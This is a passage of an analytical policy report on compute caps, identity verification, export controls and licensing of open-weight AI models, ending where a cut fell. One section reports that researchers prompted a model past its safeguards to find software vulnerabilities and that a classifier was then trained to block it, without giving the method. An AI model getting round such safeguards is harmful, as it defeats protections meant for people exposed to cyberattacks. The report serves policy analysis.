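The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also from December 2025, which used a more direct method. For each score level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models shows how quickly the compute requirement fell. Across the levels, the slopes ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgment, was close to 60×.

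A commenter on the full post objected that two models widely thought to be inefficient, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The author's overall estimate is 20×. The median seems the better guide, since one level with a slope of 30,000× can pull up an average.

The table also includes the best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews most of these estimates. The last column gives the formula's results for the low and high ends of each published range.

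| Estimate | Rate per year | Time to offset a tenfold gap | Across the published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | about 3× | 2.1 years | 1.2 to 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | 6× | 1.3 years | 0.6 years to never |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year | 0.6 to 3.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 0.8 years | none given |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.6 years | none given |
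| MIRI, author's overall view | 20× | 0.8 years | 0.4 to 3.3 years |

### Why the estimates differ

The lowest and highest rates measure different things. The 2024 study measures how fast pre-training methods improved over eleven years. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025, includes gains from post-training, and measures catch-up, which is how soon someone can repeat an existing result with less compute.

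Catch-up is faster partly because later developers can learn from earlier models, including by distillation (training on their outputs). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify. MIRI's author included them, arguing that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

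For a compute cap, the catch-up rate is the relevant one until open-weight models reach today's frontier, because a developer under the cap can learn from the large models that already exist. If the cap applied to everyone, there would be no larger model to copy beyond that point, and distillation alone does not take a developer past the best model available. Progress would then depend on new methods and data. A cap might therefore delay open-weight models only briefly in reaching today's frontier, but for much longer in moving past it.

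Researchers also disagree about whether similar estimates support one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools training and inference measurements because they give similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement among three estimates of about 3× a year is a coincidence. On that account, the gains in running cost come mostly from distilling large models into small ones, so they are weak evidence of how fast training methods improve.

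### Whether a cap would slow efficiency itself

The formula assumes that *g* stays the same after the cap takes effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small LSTMs, an older design for processing text, and small Transformers, the design behind current language models. The Transformers' advantage grew with the size of the run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

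Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, they attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they can explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. They put the overall efficiency gain at 2.1× a year, which would offset a tenfold compute gap in 3.1 years. But much of that growth came from using the same inventions in ever larger runs. Developers held to a fixed compute budget would lose that source of growth, and could also fail to discover methods that are useful only at large scale.

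*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this idea, a model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too. In that case, the erosion formula would work only for a while, and a cap could hold back models indefinitely.

The evidence for such a strong effect is weak. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch also notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily. Still, the experiments show that a rate measured while compute was growing may be too high when compute is fixed.

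### What a count of training compute leaves out

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A cap that counts only pre-training misses this. The same company usually carries out both stages for a hosted model, so a regulator can add up the compute. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can do more reinforcement learning after release, possibly without the original developer knowing.

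Models also perform better when they use more computing power to answer, since they can work longer on a problem or attempt it many times. A host can limit this, but only the cost of hardware limits the owner of a downloaded model. That cost can be low. MIRI's post cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Running a model with enough computing power to be dangerous might still require a large cluster, which inspectors watching for training could notice.

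Developers can also train a published model further, so that its total compute exceeds the cap. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²³. A second developer trains it with another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Each has stayed under the cap, but the resulting model has received 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third could merge it with another published model using very little compute, though the result might not match a model trained with the combined compute. To prevent this, a law would have to count the compute used to train every earlier model that a new one builds on, and regulators would need to know which models those were. Outsiders can't build on a hosted model in this way unless the company gives them access.

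A developer could also split one long training run into several legally separate ones, or spread it over many small data centres. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. An organisation training a closed model must own or trust every site. Open-weight contributors can pass unfinished versions to one another in public, which makes splitting easier to organise but also makes the project easier to find.

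A limit on each training run also leaves research mostly untouched. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases that finding on the finances of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A capped developer could spend the rest of its R&D compute budget on experiments that raise efficiency, and would have good reason to do so.

### Open-weight models and three possible caps

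The following figures show which models a cap would have stopped. All are for training compute, and they vary in quality.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Lowest of the three caps that would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024, for comparison) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Strong: stated by Meta | 10²⁶ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 7.8 × 10²³ | Moderate: MIRI's calculation | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | about 3 × 10²³ | Weak: Epoch AI equates it with GPT-3 | 10²⁴ |
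| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Moderate: Epoch AI's estimate | 10²⁵ |
| Hypothetical large model of 2026 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | Very weak: assumed inputs | 10²⁵ |

The Llama figure appears in Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* and follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The last row assumes 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. With the same active parameter count, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 42 trillion tokens, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 417 trillion. So a real 2026 model could well be on either side of the 10²⁵ line.

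When a developer doesn't disclose its inputs, Epoch AI may estimate training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates can help a regulator guess which developers have exceeded a compute cap, but they aren't evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are calculated by assuming it does.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped none of these models. It would have restricted closed developers first, because the largest runs have probably exceeded that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such a cap could help open-weight developers by limiting their main competitors. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp could have used more than twice its actual compute without reaching the cap.

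A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked the training of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which used 3.8 times that amount. If training efficiency grew 3× a year, an equally capable model could be trained under the cap 1.2 years after DeepSeek's release in September 2025. At 6× a year it would take nine months, and at 60× four months. MIRI's forecast was that by September 2026 some model would match the DeepSeek model's score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the cap, though the 80 percent interval extends to 1.9 × 10²⁴, which is above it. Anyone who wants that level of capability can already download DeepSeek's model.

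### Compute as a measure of capability

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws rely on compute mainly because it works as an early, though imperfect, filter. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Inspectors can look for buildings, electricity use and chip deliveries, but these wouldn't help them find an unusually good training method.

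Compute also appears to matter most at the frontier, where regulators are most worried. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold there over the period studied, while shared algorithmic improvements added a factor of 7.5. But a single compute threshold is an imprecise measure of capability. In the same analysis, developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for a given capability, and the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

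Open-weight developers have a particular reason to be on the efficient side of that spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes many of them, and many Chinese companies, as short of compute and so under pressure to use it efficiently. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, a much shorter lag than their compute alone would suggest. A cap would most restrict developers who use compute inefficiently, who don't necessarily have the most dangerous models.

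Supporters of compute limits reply that the number can be revised, but different purposes may require moving it in opposite directions. A reporting threshold meant to cover only the frontier has to rise as more models cross it. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A cap meant to hold capability constant instead has to fall by the factor *g* every year. At 6× a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10²² after two years. Three A100 chips running at peak speed for a year could perform that many operations, so a training run that reached the cap would no longer need a large, visible data centre.

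Barnett accepts that continued efficiency gains would eventually defeat a compute cap, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. He proposes restricting both training and research that raises general AI capability. He thinks a pause longer than a few months would need some restriction of this kind on research, and acknowledges that it may be difficult to enforce across borders. For open-weight developers, this would be much broader than a cap, since it could cover publishing methods as well as training large models.

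Revising the cap also comes too late for weights developers have already published. If a government reviews its cap every two years and efficiency grows sixfold a year, the effective limit rises 36-fold between reviews.

Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute as an alternative legal measure. Using it would build the correction into the rule, but a regulator would have to choose a value for *g*. If the regulator chose 6, then after two years the cap would be four times tighter than intended if the true rate was 3, and about seven times too loose if it was 16.

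## How do identity checks work when a model can be downloaded?

Unlike compute caps, which restrict developers, identity checks restrict the people who want to use a model. They work only where a company can refuse those people access. For a hosted model, that company is the provider. For an open-weight model, it may be a cloud company that rents out chips, a website that distributes the files, or the maker of an application built on the model. None of them can check someone who already has the files and a computer that can run them.

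### Customers of a hosted model

The host, or a contractor working for it, checks users' identity. Anthropic accepts physical passports, national identity cards and driver's licences, but not photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs. People verifying an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Users may see the request for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine account check. After verification, the host mostly has to assume that whoever logs in is the person who was verified.

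A check of this kind shows who someone is, but that may not be the information a law requires. A driver's licence, for example, usually gives a date of birth but not a nationality. Business accounts are even harder to check because the host can verify the company, but the company's employees use the model through its account, and its software may pass on requests from its customers.

Someone who runs the weights locally has no account with a host, so the question of identity never comes up.

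### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the U.S. government imposed, without notice, a nationality rule on two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

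Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, by keepingpacenews, reports that Amazon told senior officials on a Thursday evening and that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter by the following evening.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were needed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

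Anthropic could not separate these people from its other users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with entities incorporated elsewhere. To apply that definition, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship and, for non-citizens, immigration status. A passport check would have wrongly excluded an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Texas, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French tourist in New York.

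The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations listed in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as also covering those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organizations at around 100. Fable 5 remained restricted.
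- On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds followed soon after, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.
- Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions when the National Law Review described the episode in July.

The letter of 26 June made verification manageable because Anthropic no longer needed the nationality of each person using Mythos 5, only the name of the organization that held the account. Hosts can check that name, and they usually know it already from the contract.

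Fable 5's public return depended instead on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic trained the classifier and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Engadget cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Neither account mentions a nationality check for ordinary users. In practice, the nationality rule shut off Fable 5 for 19 days while the government and Anthropic negotiated over the model's safeguards.

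#### What the order would have required of business customers

A lasting order would have required checks well beyond Anthropic's login page. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the duty could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sent prompts to the models. If a foreign contractor used an office program that sent prompts to Fable 5, the employer might have needed a licence too.

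In such a case, Anthropic sees only the employer's account, not the contractor. Full enforcement of the rule would have required every business customer to check the nationality of its staff, and perhaps of its own customers, and block the foreign ones. Companies that handle controlled military technology already do this for their employees, but a shop with a chatbot on its website has no comparable procedure.

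#### Whether hosted access is an export

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review doubts that using Fable 5 counts as such a release, because a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. In 2016 the bureau that administers the regulations wrote that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The bureau has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

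The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. The essay compares this to compiled software. Skilled engineers can, with effort, work out a compiled program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, a week before the Commerce Department lifted it.

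According to ModernAction's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, a House bill, H.R. 2683, would extend export-control law to remote access. That would give the government a firmer basis for restricting hosted services, but the hosts would still need a way to tell which users are foreign.

#### Why no such order could work on published weights

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the evening of 12 June. The Commerce Department could have ordered Anthropic to take down its files, but Anthropic could not have disabled the downloaded copies, and it would not have known who held them or what nationality those people were.

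The later stages would have failed too. Anthropic could not have limited existing copies to 100 approved organizations. It could have trained the same new classifier, but that runs alongside the model on the host's servers, and people running their own copies could leave it out. Controls on access to a hosted model can take effect immediately and be reversed, as they were in June, but publication can't be undone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on such models, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is a licence requirement before publication, though whether the law allows that is a separate question.

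In the case of Amazon's finding, the order also withheld little from anyone with a good open-weight model. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, could produce the one working demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only what Amazon had demonstrated. It describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a nationality rule for Mythos 5 might have denied foreign users something they could not download.

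### Verified access for cyber and biology work

AI laboratories also use identity checks to give some customers fewer restrictions than the public. A security researcher testing a company's defences asks many of the same questions as an attacker, and a filter often cannot distinguish between them. Verification lets the laboratory relax the filter for people it has reason to trust.

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations, while OpenAI added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. Their approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October, has three tiers, and OpenAI now runs two tiers under the name Daybreak.

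| Tier | Work it is for | Who may apply | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check; for organizations, multi-factor login and access keys replaced at least weekly |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | At most 75 users; background checks; proof of relevant work |
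| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized testing of power grids, flight systems and similar | Organizations | At most 25 users; in-depth review with the U.S. government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive security work | Individuals and organizations | For individuals: aged 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

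These checks require more than an ID card. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with offensive security certifications, publishes information about its services, and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. Many of the security conditions, such as background checks on staff, rely on the organization's own attestation.

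To address account sharing, OpenAI also requires individual applicants to register a physical security key, which is harder to pass to strangers than a password. It may verify enterprise customers as organizations rather than asking each employee for ID, which again leaves the employer to control its own staff.

Both companies restrict resale, because otherwise one verified customer could serve any number of unverified ones. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from passing access to third parties. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients, and does not yet accept products in which a client can prompt the model directly. Anthropic also generally keeps data from enrolled users so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

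In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, compares identity checks for AI models to banking. Banks identify each customer, learn what activity is normal for that customer, and examine high-risk customers more closely. The comparison holds for a hosted model because the host can monitor accounts as a bank does, but a person running downloaded weights at home has no account to monitor.

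OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered vetted institutions working in areas such as biodefence a version that answered more questions about research with both peaceful and harmful uses, but kept safeguards against weapons work. As in the cyber programmes, access depends on vetting, but the checks cover the institution and its planned research instead of a penetration tester's credentials.

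Open-weight developers cannot offer tiers like these within a single published model. They must choose one set of refusals for everyone, and any user with modest skill can remove them. If a developer publishes a version with fewer refusals to help defenders, attackers get it too. The developer could publish a model with more refusals and host one with fewer for verified customers, but this restricts access only to abilities that the published model lacks. A closed laboratory's tiers have a similar limit, because they no longer keep an ability from unverified users once an open-weight model has it.

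### Customers of rented computing power

People without suitable hardware can rent it from a cloud provider, which can then ask who they are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, as banks have, and would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers had one too.

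Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and internet addresses, and worked out whether the customer or its real owners were foreign. They would have verified the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account. They would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

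The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the reports on training. Public comment closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the direct instruction behind the training reports. The identification requirement kept its legal basis in the 2021 order, but it doesn't bind anyone while it remains a proposal.

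Even if finalized, the proposed rule would have had little effect on the use of downloaded models. The AI reports concerned training, so a foreign customer who rented chips only to run an open-weight model would have had to show identification but would not have triggered a report. An American customer would only have had to establish that they were American. Customers of providers outside the United States would mostly have avoided both the identification and reporting requirements, unless the provider resold American services. People using their own hardware would have faced no checks.

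A January 2026 Commerce Department rule on exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China requires cloud companies that receive the chips to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to the National Law Review. The rule does nothing to identify people who run weights that are already public.

### Visitors to a download site

Some developers ask for information before they let someone download a model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a developer can "gate" a model so that visitors have to log in, share their username and email address with the developer, and accept its terms. The developer can add questions, such as which country a visitor is in or who employs them, and can approve requests automatically or one at a time.

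The developer or the site checks a visitor's details once, before the download. It usually confirms only that the visitor controls an email address and accepts the rest without checking. A developer could ask for passports instead, which would make the list of first recipients more reliable but would not identify anyone who got the files from them.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case. About a week later, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network, and anyone could then download the model without applying to Meta. This kind of screening becomes ineffective once a single approved applicant, or one person with access to an applicant's files, shares the weights.

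#### Licence terms

A licence can legally restrict who may use a model after it is downloaded. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 did not give individuals living in the European Union, or companies based there, rights to the models that process images. This restriction did not apply to people using products built on those models. But nothing in the files checks where a user lives, so the models also run for people the licence excludes.

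Licence terms bind the person who accepts them. Suppose Alice accepts a licence that forbids use by anyone under 18 and requires her to pass on the same terms. If she gives the model files to Bob without mentioning the licence, she has broken her agreement, but Bob has not agreed to anything. The developer may have a claim against Alice if it can discover that the copy came from her.

Copyright could bind Bob without his agreement, since copying a protected work generally requires permission. But whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because they are numbers produced by an automated process and copyright in the United States requires a human author. To enforce it, a developer would also need to know that Bob exists, and it would not learn this from a copy running on a private computer.

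Many open-weight developers do not try to restrict users. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material as long as they keep its copyright and licence notice. Requiring users to prove their identity would conflict with the purpose of such a licence. Slater considers it a strength of open-source software that the original developer generally cannot withdraw permission from people who have already downloaded it.

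### Users of an application

An ordinary user may deal most directly with a company that makes a chatbot app, perhaps from an open-weight model, but neither trained the model nor rents out chips. Laws that protect minors mostly cover companies like this.

Anthropic hosts Claude and asks all new users of the consumer product to confirm that they are at least 18. If it detects signs that a user is younger, it disables the account until the user passes an age check. The user can upload an ID, share proof of age from Yoti's app, or take a selfie from which Yoti, Anthropic's contractor, estimates their age. Most adults therefore never show any evidence. This method depends on monitoring conversations or accounts, which nobody does for a model running on a family's own computer.

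#### Who counts as a chatbot provider

Whether an age-check law covers open-weight models depends on its definitions. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, defines a chatbot as an interactive computer service *or software application* that accepts open-ended input and produces new, adaptive responses. The definition excludes applications limited to a narrow purpose.

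Suppose a company publishes weights, a volunteer publishes a free desktop program that can load them, and a 15-year-old installs both. The weights alone are probably not a chatbot under this definition, since a file of numbers accepts no input until a program runs it. The program with the weights loaded fits the definition much better, and running locally doesn't change that.

The draft would require every chatbot developer to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the section containing this requirement has no exemption for small developers. It is unclear from the draft whether the developer in this example is the volunteer, the company or both. If the company had also offered the model through its own chat website, it would clearly be a chatbot developer for that website.

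The draft incorporates the GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal first introduced as a separate bill in October 2025. As introduced, that bill covers anyone who owns or operates a chatbot or otherwise makes one available to people in the United States. It would require every user to have an account and pass an age check that relies on more than a self-declared birthday. A commercial host could comply. The volunteer might be covered as someone who makes a chatbot available, but the desktop program has no accounts. If the volunteer added accounts and an age check, users could remove them from the code or use an older version.

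California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, uses a narrower definition. It applies to operators who give users in the state access to a platform for "companion" chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs. Ordinary customer service bots are excluded. An app company that builds a virtual friend from an open-weight model is an operator, but a developer that only publishes weights has a good argument that it runs no platform. SB 243 requires extra precautions when the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, and a developer without contact with users would rarely know that.

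Age checks in apps fall on whoever runs the service, often a host, and that company can usually comply. The difficult cases arise when a definition also covers software that someone else runs.

#### California's age-signal law

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to make the user's age range available to applications. An app can then treat a child differently without examining an ID. But the age range is based on what someone enters at setup, which the system does not verify.

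Slater explains why open-source developers objected. Volunteers and small teams maintain many versions of Linux, a family of free operating systems, and these versions may have no central user accounts. The text also seemed to place duties on people whose code others later build into an operating system or application. The writer of one component could have become responsible for an age check in a product they did not control.

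Legislators revised the text in a second bill, AB 1856, which limits the law to stand-alone consumer applications and operating systems. The bill also excludes from the definition of "operating system provider" any entity that distributes an operating system or application under a licence letting recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The revision affects AI models, although it was not written for them. A file of weights, or a code library for running models, looks like a component rather than a stand-alone consumer application. A chat app on a commercial operating system could receive the age signal whether its model ran on a server or on the device. An app running the same weights on a freely licensed version of Linux may have no signal to receive. Slater considers this reasonable because legal duties should follow what each party knows and controls.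 The drawback is that a teenager who can install Linux can avoid the signal, although one with that much skill could probably have entered a false birth date anyway.

### Privacy and access

Many objections to identity checks concern the evidence that users have to hand over. This can include a face scan, and users can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that users worried about how their data would be stored and used. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that a face scan may be biometric information under Illinois law, and that people discuss very private matters with chatbots through accounts that used to be pseudonymous.

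Anthropic replies that it uses the data only for verification and legal or safety obligations, and does not train models on it. Persona holds the ID images. Anthropic can view them there, for example when someone appeals, but does not copy them. These commitments do not remove the risk of a breach at Persona, and the companies may still have to hand over records in response to a valid legal request.

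Some checks can work with less data. Yoti deletes the images from its age check once it has a result, and passes on only that result. A contractor could in principle do the same for nationality or professional accreditation, telling the host only whether the user qualifies. This would not suit the higher cyber tiers, where the laboratory wants to link unusual activity to a known person or organization.

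Checks also exclude people with legitimate reasons to use a model. Independent researchers, however skilled, cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and they cannot apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red through the ordinary process. A new testing firm may have to wait a year. People whose only ID is digital or temporary can't complete Anthropic's check. The June order went further and excluded foreign users whatever their purpose. According to the National Law Review, President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that if America could turn models off overnight, it would hurt both the economies that depend on them and the American companies that sell them.

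Defenders of verified access reply that the realistic alternative is often less access for everyone. A host that can't tell a hospital's security team from the people attacking the hospital has to refuse the same request from both. Verification also makes it more expensive to open large numbers of fake accounts, including those used to collect answers for distillation.

If checks become more intrusive, some users who object to them will run open-weight models on their own machines, and hosts will see less of what people do with AI.

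## Can a government license or forbid the publication of weights?

Before publication, the developer holds the only copies of a model's weights, so a law that applies then doesn't have to track copies afterwards. No American statute requires a licence to publish weights, and the export regulations exclude most published material. Congress or the Commerce Department could try to change that, but the courts haven't decided whether weights are speech, and the Constitution allows far less licensing of speech than of goods. In October 2026 China proposed licences for exporting the weights of its leading models.

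### What American export rules cover

Export controls, as Cremean (2026) defines them, are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. For most civilian technology, the authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the detailed rules. A developer that wants to know whether it needs a licence works through four questions:

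1. *Is the transfer an export?* Sending an item out of the country counts, whether by ship or over a network. So does a "deemed export" to a foreign person inside the United States.
2. *Do the regulations cover the item?* They usually cover unpublished software and technology held in the United States, and usually don't cover published material.
3. *Does this kind of item need a licence for that country?* The bureau keeps a list of controlled items. Most unlisted ones can go to most countries freely.
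4. *Does the recipient or the intended use require a licence anyway?* Sales to certain companies, or for foreign military intelligence, can need one even for an unlisted item.

Export controls normally don't apply to weights posted on a public website, even though posting makes them available abroad and so looks like an export. The controls exclude published software and technology, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, and posting on an open website is enough to qualify. The same exclusion covers textbooks, conference papers and open-source programs.

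A model released under the MIT licence easily fits this definition. Meta's first LLaMA model fitted it less well, because Meta approved applicants one at a time. A developer that releases weights only to selected researchers can therefore have more export-control obligations than one that releases them to everyone.

The exclusion has exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations until its developer notifies the government. Ready-to-use files for making a gun on a 3D printer or other automated machine stay under the regulations even after someone posts them online. Weights resemble the gun files in that a computer runs them directly and people rarely read them. The precedent suggests that the Commerce Department could write a similar exception for weights without waiting for Congress, though a court could still strike it down.

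For now, the regulations mainly affect private transfers, such as a laboratory sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner. The department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular item needs a licence, as it told Anthropic in June. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds for that letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require a licence where an item might reach foreign military-intelligence users.

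Nobody has tested whether such a letter could stop a developer from publishing. The department would have little trouble showing a risk, since every intelligence service in the world can get published weights. It could argue that the regulations cover the weights because they are still unpublished when the letter arrives. The developer could reply that the regulations stop applying as soon as it posts the files. This argument would be much stronger if the letter came a day after publication.

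An ordinary export licence allows transfers to some recipients and not to others. Just Security points out that such controls would force developers of open models to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access. A government licensing open weights could therefore only permit or forbid their publication.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only with physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by markers such as serial numbers. This conflicts with Khawam's view. The conflict is smaller if the control applies before release, while the weights are still on the developer's servers, or if it applies to the chips.

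### The January 2025 rule on weights

The United States once wrote an export control specifically for weights. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, in its last week in office, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The bureau exempted published weights from the controls on the grounds that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks at the time. This reasoning left room for the bureau to decide differently later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption as so broad that it left most open-source AI development outside the controls.

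The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so export controls on a closed model would have ended once a published model surpassed it. This makes sense for protecting a technological lead, since a rival gains nothing from stealing weights worse than those it can download. It makes much less sense for keeping a dangerous ability away from attackers, because the control would disappear just as the ability became available to everyone.

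The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Accounts usually treat this announcement as the withdrawal, but the formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, in a chip rule published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the government never enforced the earlier one. The control on weights thus remained formally in place for about 22 months but had no practical effect.

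### China's proposed licence

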